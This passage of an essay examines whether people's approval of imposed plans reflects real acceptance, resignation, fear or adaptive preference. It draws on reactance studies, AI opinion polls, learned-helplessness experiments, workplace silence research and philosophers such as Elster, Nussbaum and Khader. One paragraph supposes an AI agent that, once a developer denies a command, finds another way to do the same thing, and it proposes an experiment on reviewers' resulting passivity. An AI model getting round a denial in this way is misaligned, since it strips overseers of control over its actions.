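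Feeling reactance doesn't always change what people intend to do, however. Most of the research in a review by the McMaster Health Forum (2024) found that vaccine mandates increased reactance. Yet the experiments on employer mandates and vaccine passports mostly found no effect on people's intention to get vaccinated, and one suggested that passports for travel and sporting events might increase it. One reason may be that researchers now usually measure reactance as a mixture of anger and negative thoughts, and a person can be angry about a rule and still comply with it. The experiments also used hypothetical mandates, which may provoke less anger than a real one from a person's own employer.

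The Miami detergent ban is harder to reconcile with Laurin and colleagues' explanation, because it was already in force when residents reacted against it. They could reply that the ban was not absolute, since residents could drive to another city to buy the detergent, just as students below the drinking age can often find a drink. This reply is consistent with their definition, which counts a restriction as less absolute if it is hard to enforce. But people can evade most real restrictions to some extent, so to predict whether they will rationalize or resist one, researchers would need to measure how final it seems to them before measuring how they feel about it.

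### Whether talk of inevitable AI quiets people or rouses them

Critics often accuse AI companies of presenting the technology itself as a settled outcome. In May 2026, Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* reported that executives at several leading AI companies considered AI as inevitable as the rise of the internet. Tacheva, Appedu and Wright (2024) examine such claims critically in *AI as "Unstoppable" and Other Inevitability Narratives in Tech*. *How to be 'anti-AI' in the 21st century* calls on people to contest AI despite an overwhelming sense that there is no alternative. People who believe these claims may accept AI or give up on opposing it, but the claims may provoke those who don't believe them to resist.

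No experiment seems to have tested this by telling randomly chosen people that AI is inevitable. *Wired to fail?* describes the closest design, a 2026 climate change experiment in which some participants read that human psychology makes inaction unavoidable, while others read about successful campaigns or an unrelated subject. The abstract gives no results, but researchers could adapt the design to AI.

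Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang have tested how predicted dates for advances in AI affect people's views. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes their March 2024 survey of 2,440 American adults. Three groups read that experts expected AI to become capable of replacing workers in many professions, with each group given a different year (2026, 2030 or 2060). A control group received no timeline. Participants then estimated when their own and other people's jobs would be automated, rated how worried they were about losing work, and said whether they supported policies such as limits on automation.

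The forecasts hardly affected their policy views. Reading any of them somewhat increased concern about unemployment from technology, but only the 2060 date significantly increased worry about job loss. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found that date more credible than a warning of imminent disruption. According to the press release, shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which is hard to reconcile with the 2060 result. The experiment made people neither less nor more likely to demand limits on automation. It can't show how they would respond to a claim of inevitability, because all three forecasts said that this kind of AI was coming and differed only in when.

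An older experiment by Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020), reported in *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, is sometimes relevant to this debate because it used an article they call "fatalistic". In January 2020, they asked about 500 Americans with management experience whether fictional companies should adopt AI for hiring or lending. Some read this article, which argued that nobody can fully rid AI of bias and that companies should therefore avoid it. Others read an article arguing that a biased algorithm may still be fairer than the people it replaces, and the rest read neither.

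Compared with reading no article, reading the fatalistic article lowered managers' recommendations to adopt AI by 0.28 standard deviations, while reading the other article raised them by 0.19. But the fatalistic article presented bias as inevitable, not AI, so managers were still free to reject AI and the article gave them a reason to. The article also did not clearly make them think bias was harder to fix, so a belief in inevitability may not have caused the drop. They did come to think lawsuits and bad publicity were more likely, which would be an ordinary business reason for caution.

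*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether political messages about AI move people to act. The experiment surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read an invented political statement that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about the economic effects of AI and automation. The pessimistic statement increased the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one reduced it by 2.6. Statements that were not pessimistic made people about 3 points less willing to sign a petition. The optimistic statement could have calmed people by promising them new jobs, so these results aren't evidence that presenting AI as inevitable calms them. Almost 43% of participants said they would sign a petition, but only around 3% did.

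Polls show that many Americans expect AI to change their lives for the worse. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, a February 2026 survey of 1,741 registered voters, 70% expected AI to make their lives somewhat or very different within five years. Of those, 43% expected the change to be negative and 25% expected it to be positive. According to Axios, the share of Americans with negative views of AI has risen from 34% to just over 50% in three years. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), which compares two waves of a survey, found that people wanted more human control over decisions after generative AI became widespread than before.

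These figures show that expecting AI has not been enough to make most people welcome it, but they can't show what effect talk of inevitability had. Over the same years people also used AI themselves, read about job losses and worried about electricity bills, and there is no comparable group that didn't hear AI was inevitable. Stanford data cited by Axios also show opinion moving the other way, with the share of people worldwide who expect AI to do more good than harm rising from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025.

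Opposition to data centres is the clearest evidence that people will still resist a technology its makers regard as inevitable. A survey of 1,330 American adults by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in February and March 2026 found that 49% opposed building new data centres in their area and 21% supported it. Axios reports that a record number of projects were cancelled in the first quarter of the year amid local resistance. This pattern would fit Laurin and colleagues' explanation, since residents may see AI as certain to spread but a particular building as something they can stop. It would also fit the simpler explanation that people dislike noise and higher electricity bills. To tell the two apart, a pollster could describe the same data centre to every resident, tell a random half that the council has approved it and the rest that the council has yet to vote, and compare how many object.

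## The view that people stop objecting without changing their minds

If that pollster found fewer objections among residents who believed the council had approved the data centre, those residents might still dislike it as much as anyone but see no reason to say so. Rationalization and reactance both change how much a person likes a plan, but falling silent reduces the number of objections without changing how much anyone likes it. A firm that counts objections therefore can't tell whether people have come to accept the plan or have only stopped objecting.

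The best-known research on giving up began with dogs.

### Dogs that could not stop the shocks

In the 1960s, graduate students at the University of Pennsylvania noticed by accident that dogs given unavoidable electric shocks later failed to escape ones they could easily have escaped. The cause could have been the shocks themselves or the dogs' lack of control over them. *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock* (Seligman and Maier, 1967) separated the two possibilities.

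Seligman and Maier used three groups of eight dogs. On the first day they strapped one group into a harness and gave each dog 64 shocks, which it could end by pressing a panel with its head. A "yoked" group received 64 shocks in the same harness, but pressing the panel did nothing. Each shock lasted as long as the corresponding shock had lasted, on average, in the first group, so both groups received about the same amount of shock but only the first could control it. Most of the yoked dogs stopped pressing after about 30 shocks. The third group received no shocks that day.

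The next day, each dog went into a box with two compartments separated by a shoulder-high barrier. In each of ten trials, the lights dimmed, and ten seconds later a shock came through the floor. A dog could avoid the shock by jumping the barrier within those ten seconds, or end it by jumping later.

| Experience on the first day | Average failures to escape, out of 10 | Dogs that failed at least 9 times |
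|---|---|---|
| Shocks the dog could end | 2.63 | 0 of 8 |
| Shocks the dog could not end | 7.25 | 6 of 8 |
| No shocks | 2.25 | 1 of 8 |

Seligman and Maier tested the six passive dogs again a week later, and five still failed every time. Some yoked dogs occasionally jumped the barrier and ended a shock, but then endured the next one. Seligman and Maier concluded that the dogs had learned that nothing they did affected the shocks, and had carried this expectation into the box.

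Their second experiment is more encouraging. Nine dogs escaped shocks in the box before receiving 64 inescapable shocks in the harness. Back in the box, these dogs escaped normally. In the harness, they had also pressed the panels more than dogs without that early success, even though pressing did nothing. Another group had received shocks in the box that jumping did not end, and these dogs became passive, so the protection came from having escaped before rather than from being used to the box.

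### Students and a loud noise

In *Locus of Control and Learned Helplessness*, Hiroto (1974) repeated the experiment with 96 students and an unpleasantly loud tone. Two groups heard the tone 30 times, after a recording told them they could do something to stop it. Both groups had a button, but only one group's button worked. A third group skipped this stage. All the students then tried a new device that let them stop the tone by sliding a knob to the correct side. Those whose button hadn't worked failed on more than 50% of trials, compared with 13% for those whose button had worked and 11% for those who had skipped the first stage.

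Unlike Seligman and Maier, Hiroto did not match the groups' exposure. Students with the useless button heard five seconds of noise on each trial, while the others heard an average of 1.4 seconds, so some of the difference could be due to the extra noise. The two groups rated the noise as about equally unpleasant, though.

A less famous part of the experiment is more relevant to a plan that looks settled. Before the knob task, half the students heard that stopping the tone depended on their own skill. The other half heard that the experimenter controlled the solution and that they would be guessing. The task was the same for everyone. Students who thought they were guessing prevented the tone about half as often, 3.2 times in 18 trials compared with 6.1, although they were no more likely to let it run to the end. These instructions had reduced people's efforts, and Hiroto found no sign that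 the effect depended on earlier failure.

Hiroto and Seligman (1975) used tasks closer to desk work. Students who had faced insoluble problems later failed to escape noise, and inescapable noise made students worse at solving anagrams. But people don't always give up. In *Effects of experimentally induced expectancies of external control*, Roth and Bootzin (1974) gave some of their 28 undergraduates random feedback on a task and expected them to become passive. Instead, these students made more attempts than the others to control an unpleasant event in the next task. Camille Wortman and Jack Brehm suggested in 1975 that people who lose control first try to regain it (reactance) and give up only if the loss continues. If so, a firm that overrides its staff might hear more objections at first and fewer later.

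### How people explain their failures

Some people who fail to stop a noise give up on everything that follows, while others give up only on the noise. Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale argued in *Learned Helplessness in Humans* (1978) that the difference depends on how people explain the failure. They may attribute it to themselves or to something outside them, to a lasting cause or a temporary one, and to a cause that affects many situations or just this one. Believing the cause is lasting should make people passive for longer, and believing it is general should make them passive in more situations. Blaming themselves should also lower their self-esteem.

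Suppose an employee objected to the firm's last software change and her objection changed nothing. If she decides that management never listens, she has a lasting, general explanation and will probably keep quiet about the database. If she decides that her manager was in a hurry that week, she has no reason to keep quiet. A colleague who decides that he doesn't understand databases well enough to object might stay silent about this move but speak up about office hours.

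Abramson and colleagues connect their theory to the work of the psychologist Albert Bandura, who observed that people may give up either because they doubt their own ability or because they expect no response however well they perform. A reviewer who can't follow an agent's code needs training or a clearer explanation. If she understands the code but has watched the firm ignore every report, more training won't help, and the firm needs to behave differently.

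The 1978 theory at first mainly explained earlier results. One was a 1975 experiment by Susan Roth and Larry Kubal in which students failed at a task and then went to what they thought was an unrelated study. They did worse in the second study if they had been told that the first task predicted college grades than if they had been told it was an experiment in learning. Abramson and colleagues think that students who heard the task predicted grades blamed their failure on a general lack of intelligence, but they acknowledge that nobody had yet tested their theory's new predictions.

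### Passivity as the default

In *Learned Helplessness at Fifty* (2016), Maier and Seligman concluded that their original theory had the process backwards. Their dogs were passive because prolonged shock makes animals passive by default, not because they had learned to be. Animals can instead learn that they have control.

Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023), in *From helplessness to controllability*, explain how the mistake arose. In 1967, the dogs that could end their shocks later behaved like dogs that had received none. The same results would appear if shock made every dog passive and the experience of control cancelled the effect, but it seemed natural to infer that controllable shock has no effect and that the yoked dogs were the ones that had learned something.

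Later experiments on rats supported this second reading. A long series of shocks strongly activates brainstem cells that release serotonin. If researchers block these cells, the rats don't become passive after the shocks, and if they activate the cells with a drug, rats become passive without any shock. When a rat can end the shocks by turning a wheel, part of its prefrontal cortex detects the connection and reduces the activity of the brainstem cells.

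The change in the brainstem cells wears off within days, which also helps to explain why passivity usually lasts only two or three days after a single session. The original theory had trouble explaining this, since an animal that has learned something should remember it for longer. However, Seligman and Groves (1970), in *Nontransient learned helplessness*, found that dogs were still passive a week after several spaced sessions of inescapable shock, whereas a single session had only a temporary effect.

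The two theories have different implications for supervision. If people learn to be helpless, a firm could keep objections coming by never teaching its staff that objecting is useless. If people under prolonged strain are passive unless they have learned that they have control, that would not be enough, and reviewers may need to have refused something and seen the refusal work. The 1967 results for dogs that first learned to escape support this advice under either theory. *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog* (Seligman, Maier and Geer, 1968) also supports it. In that follow-up, the researchers helped passive dogs recover by repeatedly making them perform the movement that ended the shock.

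Success may not be enough by itself, though. Baratta and colleagues report that female rats learned to turn the wheel as well as males but got no protection from it. The females seem to have learned the movement as a habit. They were protected when researchers shifted their learning to the brain system that tracks the results of actions. Whether anything similar happens in people is unknown, but a reviewer who denies requests by reflex, without noticing what happens next, may learn little about her own influence.

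### A reviewer at a screen

None of this research shows that one plan with a date on it makes anyone helpless. The dogs received 64 shocks, and Hiroto's students heard 30 blasts of noise that they were trying to stop. Trying seems to matter, because Abramson and colleagues describe experiments in which people who were asked not to do anything about inescapable noise listened to it and did not become helpless. Staff who read "scheduled for the 14th" and never try to object are more like these listeners than the yoked dogs.

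They more likely keep quiet because they think objecting is futile, and they may well be right. The dogs in the learned helplessness experiments failed to escape when they could have, whereas a person who keeps quiet about a plan that really is final has made no mistake. The next plan would show which explanation is right, because someone who had learned to be helpless would often stay quiet even if the firm convincingly described that plan as open to change.

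The new theory gives no more reason than the old one to expect helplessness after a single announcement. Passivity is the default response to prolonged adversity, and reading a memo about a database is not prolonged adversity. There is also no reason to expect passivity from a rested reviewer when an agent asks for permission to edit a file.

Repeated failure is a more realistic worry with AI agents. Suppose a developer denies a command and the agent finds another way to do the same thing, as Salerno and colleagues warned might happen. If this happened every day for months, her position would begin to resemble that of a dog pressing a panel that does nothing, though without the pain. No experiment seems to have tested whether such a person stops trying, but Seligman and Maier's design would suit the question. Reviewers in one group could stop an agent by clicking "deny". Each reviewer in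 a second group would be paired with one in the first and would see the agent stop at the same moments as it did for their partner, whatever they clicked themselves. A third group would do unrelated work. Everyone would then supervise a new agent that obeyed every denial and sometimes attempted something harmful. If the second group let more harmful actions through than the first, lack of control would be the likely cause, because boredom and the number of interruptions would be the same in both groups.

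### Quiet places and frightened people

Political scientists have studied people who have lived for generations under a power they could not change. In *Power and Powerlessness* (1980), John Gaventa examined the Clear Fork Valley, a poor coal-mining area on the border of Tennessee and Kentucky where a British-owned company held most of the land. He asked why people with so much to complain about rarely complained. He drew on Steven Lukes's theory that the powerful can win open disputes, keep disputes from arising, and influence what people think they want.

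Gaventa argued that these forms of power build on one another. People who challenge a landowner and lose their jobs or homes become less likely to try again. Their neighbours learn from what happened to them, and eventually many people stop believing that anyone could change the situation. He called the result quiescence and denied that it was consent. In the 1970s, when outside groups offered help and some of the barriers weakened, residents began to organize against the company.

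That change suggests at least some of the grievances had been there all along. The outside groups may also have encouraged new ones, and a study of one valley can't rule this out. Gaventa's case also combines several causes of silence. A miner who might lose his house for complaining has a reason to keep quiet even if he thinks a complaint could succeed.

The economist Timur Kuran focused on this kind of pressure in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). He defined *preference falsification* as misrepresenting what one wants because of perceived social pressure. Each person has a private preference, which they would express if nobody were watching, and a public one. Kuran assumed that people differ in how many others must speak out before they do, so a small change can have a very large effect.

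Suppose ten staff privately oppose the database move. One will object whatever the others do. Two will each object once two colleagues have, and the other seven need three, four and so on up to nine colleagues to object first. The firm hears one objection. Now suppose one of the two who needed two colleagues becomes slightly braver and needs only one. She objects, which makes two objections and prompts the other to object. The remaining seven then follow one by one. The firm now hears ten objections instead of one, although nobody has changed their mind about the move.

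Kuran used this reasoning to explain why the 1989 revolutions in eastern Europe surprised so many people. He cites a poll of East Germans, taken a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, in which 76% said the revolution had totally surprised them. He also argued that silence can eventually change minds. When people keep their doubts to themselves, others stop hearing the case against the existing order and may come to accept it for lack of any alternative. Silence among today's staff could therefore lead those who join later to approve sincerely.

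Research on workplaces separates fear from futility more directly. In a 2003 study by Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin, 85% of 40 employees said that at least once they had felt unable to raise an important issue with a superior. The most common reason, mentioned by 30%, was fear of being seen as a troublemaker or complainer, while 25% mentioned futility. These figures are rough because the sample is small, and some employees may have called an objection pointless rather than admit they were afraid.

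Craig Pinder and Karen Harlos proposed a related distinction in 2001. Employees in what they called quiescent silence know that they disagree, and would speak up if it were safe. Those in acquiescent silence have given up and no longer give much thought to the alternatives. A quiescent employee could probably write down her objections to the database move in a minute, but an acquiescent one might struggle to think of any, and someone reading his survey answers could easily mistake him for a supporter.

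### Digital resignation

Online privacy is the nearest large-scale parallel to approving an AI system, because millions of people click "agree" on data-collection notices they dislike. In *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, Draper and Turow (2019) define digital resignation as wanting to control what companies know about you but feeling unable to. They regard it as a rational response to surveillance and argue that companies' routine practices encourage it.

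The idea came from *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (2015), in which Turow, Hennessy and Draper surveyed 1,506 American internet users. When asked whether they would let a supermarket collect data on their purchases in return for discounts, 43% said yes. Of those who accepted, only 32% agreed in general that such exchanges were fair, even by a generous definition, while 57% were resigned. Turow and colleagues conclude that many people appear to be trading their data for benefits because they are resigned. Marketers would instead take the 43% to mean that customers consider the exchange worthwhile.

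Turow and colleagues' own figures don't support that conclusion. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Americans Don’t Understand What Companies Can Do With Their Personal Data*, 58% of Americans were resigned in 2015, almost exactly the share among those who took the deal. Resigned people were thus no more likely than others to accept, and Turow and colleagues report no statistical relationship between the two. Believing that such deals are fair predicted acceptance better. Only 21% of the whole sample thought them fair in general, and the figures imply that about two-thirds of this group accepted the discount, compared with 37% of everyone else. The survey does show that most people who accepted did not endorse the principle, but not that they accepted because they had given up.

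The Annenberg School reports that resignation has since become more common. In a 2022 survey of 2,014 adults, funded by an unrestricted grant from Facebook, 80% said they had little control over how marketers could learn about them online. Turow, Lelkes and colleagues (2023) also report in *Americans Can't Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data* that 80% believed what companies knew about them could harm them.

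People report something similar about AI. Pew Research Center's *AI in Americans’ lives* reports that a majority of Americans feel they have little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives. The Verge Today's *Pew research americans want ai out of their personal lives* puts that majority at 57%, and the share who want more control at 61%. Draper and Turow's definition requires both feeling a lack of control and wanting more of it, so these two figures alone imply that between 18% and 57% of Americans meet it.

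In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults. Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026) reports that 49% had used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024, yet 40% expected AI to be bad for society and only 16% expected it to be good. A company therefore can't treat growing use as evidence that people welcome the technology. But many of these users may find chatbots handy and still worry about their wider effects, which needn't involve resignation. The Next Web (2026) reports from the same research that two-thirds of Americans had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively, which is closer to presumed futility.

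Siebold, Witschas and Mühlhoff (2026), in *When the Future Feels Foreclosed*, describe "AI resignation" among German school pupils aged 15 to 18 who took part in workshops in 2024 and 2025. The pupils used AI keenly but felt dependent on it, and many felt they had little power over a future in which AI seemed inevitable. Their attempts to limit their screen time had repeatedly failed, and they usually blamed their own lack of self-control rather than the design of the apps. In the terms of the 1978 theory, this is an internal explanation. Siebold and colleagues don't measure how common the resignation is, and workshops on topics such as AI narratives and data ethics may have encouraged pupils to express it.

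There is also evidence of resistance. A June 2026 survey of 2,055 British adults by RAi UK (2026) and King's College London found that people were becoming more cautious about AI, and the report describes some people limiting their use of it or refusing it.

### Telling silence from acceptance

A firm could start by asking staff both how much they like the database move and whether they would object to it. If staff who are told the move is decided like it as much as staff who are told nothing about its status, but are less willing to object, they are withholding objections without changing their minds. If both answers change together, their opinions have probably changed as well. Three further checks would help identify why someone approved.

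| Reason for approving | Anonymous answer | Request to list problems | Credible chance to cancel the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now likes the plan | Still approves | Lists few, or minor ones | Still approves |
| Fears the consequences of objecting | Objects | Lists problems if nobody can trace them | Objects only if it is safe |
| Sees no point in objecting | May approve or not reply | May list problems, or not bother | Objects |
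| Has learned to be helpless | May approve or not reply | Lists few | Stays quiet at first, and may object after seeing a refusal work |

These are predictions from the theories, and no study seems to have run all the checks on the same people. They still show why anonymity is not enough, since it removes the danger of objecting but doesn't make an objection more likely to succeed. Whether people object also depends on how much effort objecting takes compared with its chance of success.

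Written comments can reveal disagreement that a vote doesn't show. An employee might approve the move but still object in her comment that nobody has tested the backups. A blank comment is harder to interpret, since employees who are content and employees who have given up may both leave one.

People's actions once they can refuse are better evidence of what they think, as they were in the Clear Fork Valley. But if the firm reopened the decision and 20 approvers changed their votes, some might be resisting more because they now had a chance of winning, as participants in the driving experiments seemed to. The firm could check by collecting confidential comments while the move still looked certain. If an approver wrote then that she expected to lose records, and votes against the move for that reason once she can, she very probably disliked it all along.

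## Whether approval adapted to circumstances should count

Suppose the firm's checks show that an employee who once opposed the database move now sincerely likes it, but only because she is stuck with it. Philosophers disagree about whether approval like hers should count, though they have mostly debated cases where people have far more at stake.

An invented case makes their answers easier to compare. A water authority tells a small town that it will definitely build a dam, flood the valley and rehouse everyone beside the new lake. Before the announcement, 300 of the town's 1,000 adults approved of the dam. A year later 600 approve. Four of the new approvers got there in different ways:

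- A farmer went off the valley without noticing why, and now thinks it damp and cramped.
- A teacher saw that she couldn't stop the dam and set out to like it. She has taken up sailing.
- A shopkeeper read the flood records and learned that the old town was in more danger than she had thought.
- A tenant would still rather have no dam. Since there will be one, he prefers the new flat to the cash the authority offers instead, so he ticks "approve".

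### The fox and the grapes

The social theorist Jon Elster (1983) coined the term "adaptive preference" in *Sour Grapes* and took his main example from Aesop's fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and declares them sour. Richard Holton points out in his preface to the 2016 edition that the fable doesn't quite fit, because the fox is mistaken about the grapes. A fox who simply stopped wanting them would have adapted without believing anything false.

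Elster used the fox to attack a form of utilitarianism in which the best policy is the one that best satisfies people's wants. If that is right, keeping the fox from the grapes does him no harm, since he no longer wants them. Elster thought it obvious that the fox would have been better off with the grapes. He also argued that if wants adapted completely, trying to satisfy them would give a government no guidance. The town would come to like the lake if the authority built the dam and go on liking the valley if it didn't, so everyone would get what they wanted either way.

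Elster objects that a causal process changed the fox's wants "behind his back". He contrasts this with character planning, in which people recognize their limits and deliberately train themselves to want what they can have, as the teacher did. Adaptation also tends to go further than necessary. The farmer could have stopped hoping to stay in the valley without coming to despise it. Character planners more often find extra merit in what is available.

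Nussbaum explains in *Women and Human Development* that Elster thought changes of mind based on learning and experience would usually last, while adaptive preferences easily reverse. People who prefer the city while they live in the city and the country while they live in the country are adapting. If the authority cancelled the dam, the farmer would presumably come to like the valley again, but the shopkeeper would still worry about floods.

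Elster also proposed a test. If people want to do something and are free to do it or not, then necessity can't have shaped their preference. But failing the test proves little. Nobody in the town is free to refuse the dam, so even an engineer who has campaigned for it for twenty years would fail.

To learn more, the authority would have to reopen the decision and see who still wanted the dam. Even then the results could mislead. If the school has already moved and half the shops have closed, the farmer may still prefer the dam because the valley now has less to offer. And the teacher might happily give up sailing and stay, although Elster has no objection to how she came to like the lake.

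In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) argues that Elster never explained why the farmer's change of mind is worse than the teacher's. Elster calls adaptation purely causal, but deliberate planning has causes too. He calls it unconscious, but people also become hungry without deciding to, and hunger doesn't threaten their autonomy (their control over their own lives). Elster also says that planners follow preferences about what to prefer, whereas a blind drive moves the fox. Colburn responds with Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife who grew up believing she should obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she wishes she didn't feel that way. Her reluctance seems at least as much her own as her wish to be rid of it.

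Colburn answers that adaptation depends on an influence that has to stay hidden from the person. A fox who realized he was calling the grapes sour because he couldn't reach them could hardly go on believing it, whereas the teacher knows why she took up sailing and still carries on. This suggests the authority could check for adaptation without reopening the decision. It could tell approvers that people often come to like things they can't prevent, ask whether this has happened to them, and see who still approves. The check would miss anyone who sincerely but wrongly said it hadn't.

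Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, offers a different diagnosis. He thinks people like the farmer often respond to the wrong kind of reason. A man offered money to believe that the number of stars is even has a reason to believe it but no evidence that it is true. Likewise, hating a dam he can't stop makes the farmer miserable, which gives him a reason to stop hating it but doesn't make the dam any better. Enoch accepts that adapting may still be sensible, and that people under oppression may need to do it to survive.

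### Contentment in bad conditions

The economist Amartya Sen was more concerned with people who had never been able to hope for much. Nussbaum describes his example of a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In the survey, 45.6% of widowers rated their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5% of widows, although widows were generally badly deprived. A government trying to reduce reported dissatisfaction would have helped the men first.

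However, the survey doesn't show that the widows felt content. Some may have thought it unwise or pointless to complain to an official, just as employees sometimes feel about complaining to a manager. Sen's case is also weaker without medical examinations of the same women.

Martha Nussbaum, who developed Sen's ideas into a theory of what governments owe their citizens, met women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. Until a government programme reached them, they had not thought that they were malnourished or that their conditions were unhealthy. Afterwards they protested to the local government and demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor. Anyone who judged the programme by the women's satisfaction with their conditions would have concluded that it made things worse.

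Nussbaum thinks Elster's account is too strict. Children give up wanting to fly, and she herself gave up wanting to be the best opera singer in the world. Both changes have the same structure as the fox's and would fail Elster's test of freedom, but neither is a cause for concern. She argues that the women in Andhra Pradesh are different because they had stopped wanting, or had never learned to want, things to which everyone has a right.

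She therefore starts from an independent list of central opportunities, including health, literacy, bodily integrity and political liberty. When a society chooses its basic principles, she counts people's habitual preferences for having these opportunities but not their habitual preferences for going without them. The list protects opportunities, so people remain free not to use them.

Elster is suspicious of the farmer's new liking for the lake. Nussbaum would have little reason to discount it if the new town has sound houses, clean water and work, because living in a particular valley is not on her list. But if the farmer has also come to think that people like him shouldn't expect a say in such decisions, she would discount that belief.

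### Who gets to call a preference adaptive

Donald Bruckner gave the best-known defence of adaptive preferences in 2009. People who can't have what they want often do better to want something else, and he argues that many of the resulting preferences are rational and worth acting on. He distinguishes these from the bad ones by whether the person endorses them on reflection. If the farmer thinks over his liking for the lake and endorses it, he has as good a reason to plan a lakeside garden as someone who always wanted one.

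That is a persuasive account of what the farmer should do, but it doesn't follow that the authority had a good reason to flood his fields. Reflection may not help much in the worst cases either. Enoch discusses a woman who prefers to go hungry so that her husband can eat more than he needs, and who wholeheartedly approves of this preference because her society has taught her to. He thinks her approval makes her less autonomous, since it shows how deep the oppression goes.

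Serene Khader worries about the outsiders who make such judgments. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she argues that development workers and theorists misread poor women in three ways, one of which is to mistake the best of a bad set of options for what a woman wants most. They would make this mistake about the tenant if they took his tick as support for the dam.

They also overlook trade-offs that other people have imposed. A woman who has unprotected sex with her husband despite the risk of HIV may care a great deal about her health, but she could lose her income and physical safety if she refused. And they may mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation.

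Khader considers a preference adaptive in the troubling sense if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, was formed in conditions that don't support flourishing, and might change if the person examined it and lived in better conditions. She doesn't require the preference to be irrational or unconscious. She also denies that people with such preferences lack autonomy, because she thinks that label puts the fault in them and encourages outsiders to make them abandon their values. In her view, outsiders should instead start from a deliberately vague idea of flourishing and work out the details with the people concerned.

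Ann Cudd, reviewing *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, admires the three warnings but objects to part of this argument. She says that telling people they lack autonomy may be disrespectful or ineffective, but that this doesn't show they have it. Cudd has a point, but even someone who disagrees with Khader about autonomy can use her warnings. An official who wants to discount the farmer's approval should at least find out what the farmer thinks he has given up.

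*Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (2017), a defence of utilitarianism, argues that critics who cite adaptation rely on a questionable idea of what a preference is. If people's preferences include how they rank options they don't have, a utilitarian needn't count the tenant as satisfied, because he still ranks the valley first. This reply works less well for the farmer, whose ranking has changed.

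Researchers have recently disagreed about how much an adapted preference is worth. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* argues that some people adapt by changing what they mean by their reasons. For example, a resident who wanted a "close community" might once have meant neighbours she had known since childhood, but now mean houses built near one another. She can then give the same reason for supporting the opposite outcome.

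On the other side, *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings* considers how to measure people's freedom by the options they value. It argues that people's all-things-considered preferences, even when adapted, carry information about whether having an option matters to their self-expression. If so, researchers needn't replace them with the preferences a reasonable person would have. This supports using adapted preferences to measure freedom, but it doesn't show that they are equally good for other purposes.

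### Being glad afterwards

The authority might reply that the residents will be glad of the dam once they have lived beside the lake. Elizabeth Harman (2009) examines arguments of this kind in *I'll Be Glad I Did It Reasoning*. For example, someone choosing between two jobs realizes that if she takes the one that leaves more time for her family, she will be glad she did. That seems a good way to discover that she should take it.

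Suppose a couple must decide whether their deaf baby, Stevie, should have a cochlear implant. They could predict that if they refuse, they will come to love the deaf child he becomes and be glad they refused. Harman thinks this is a bad argument for refusing, because parents can reasonably be glad of a choice out of attachment to the child and the life that came of it, even if another choice would have been better. Some deaf people would reject the assumption that the implant is better, but the argument is weak even without it, because parents who chose the implant could equally expect to be glad.

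*Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (Harman, 2015) discusses a similar objection to asking mothers whether to have a child. A mother may say that it was a good decision because she is glad her particular child exists, without realizing that she could reasonably be glad of that even if the decision wasn't good. The dam would produce similar attachments. Two people who meet in the new town and have a daughter will be glad of the events that brought them together, whether or not the authority should have built the dam.

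Being glad of a change afterwards is better evidence that the change was good when people aren't also glad after the opposite change. Nussbaum observes that women who have learned to read, or to stand up to violence at home, don't want to go back, and that a story of women gladly making the opposite change would be implausible. She admits that desires are easy to manipulate, and that any political system could try to justify itself by citing desires it had produced. But she answers that people's desires don't adapt completely to their circumstances.

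For the dam, this suggests comparing the town with a similar one where the authority cancelled its plans. People tend to value a thing more once they have it, so people in both towns might be glad of how things turned out. Their gladness would then be little evidence of which decision was better. But if those who moved were glad and those who stayed wished they had moved, the authority would have a much stronger case.

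Even then it would need to ask the right question, because being happy with a situation is different from preferring it. Enoch cites research on people with colostomy bags, which collect waste through an opening in the abdomen. Patients with permanent bags were happier than those with temporary ones, but they would still have preferred to live without a bag. A resident could likewise enjoy her life by the lake and still wish the valley were there.

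People may also value different things before and after a change, and it is unclear why their later values should take priority. Richard Pettigrew argues in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that people facing such a change should give some weight to their past, present and future values. That seems fairer than counting only the latest values. But an authority that can influence residents' future values could still bias the result by building the dam.

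### Approval as evidence and as permission

The philosophers' criteria conflict in the farmer's case. Suppose he has a good new house and, on reflection, endorses his liking for the lake, but the authority made the dam look certain by skipping a public hearing he was legally entitled to.

| Whose criterion | What matters | Should the farmer's approval count? |
|---|---|---|
| Elster | Whether an unconscious process changed his wants to fit his options | No |
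| Colburn | Whether the influence on him had to stay hidden | No, if he would drop the preference on learning its cause |
| Bruckner | Whether he endorses the preference on reflection | Yes, as a reason for him to act |
| Nussbaum | Whether he has given up something to which everyone has a right | Yes about the lake, but no if he has come to accept having no say |
| Khader | Whether the preference is inconsistent with basic flourishing | Yes |
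| Enoch | Whether an injustice to him shaped the preference | Not as full permission |

Clarifying what the approval is for resolves part of this disagreement. The authority might cite the approval as evidence that the dam is good for the town, or as permission to build it.

As evidence, approval is useful only if people would be less likely to approve of a bad dam than a good one. Suppose that while the decision is open, a resident has a 70% chance of approving if the dam would be good for the town and a 40% chance if it would be bad. An observer who starts out thinking the two equally likely, and then hears one randomly chosen resident approve, should become 64% confident that the dam is good:

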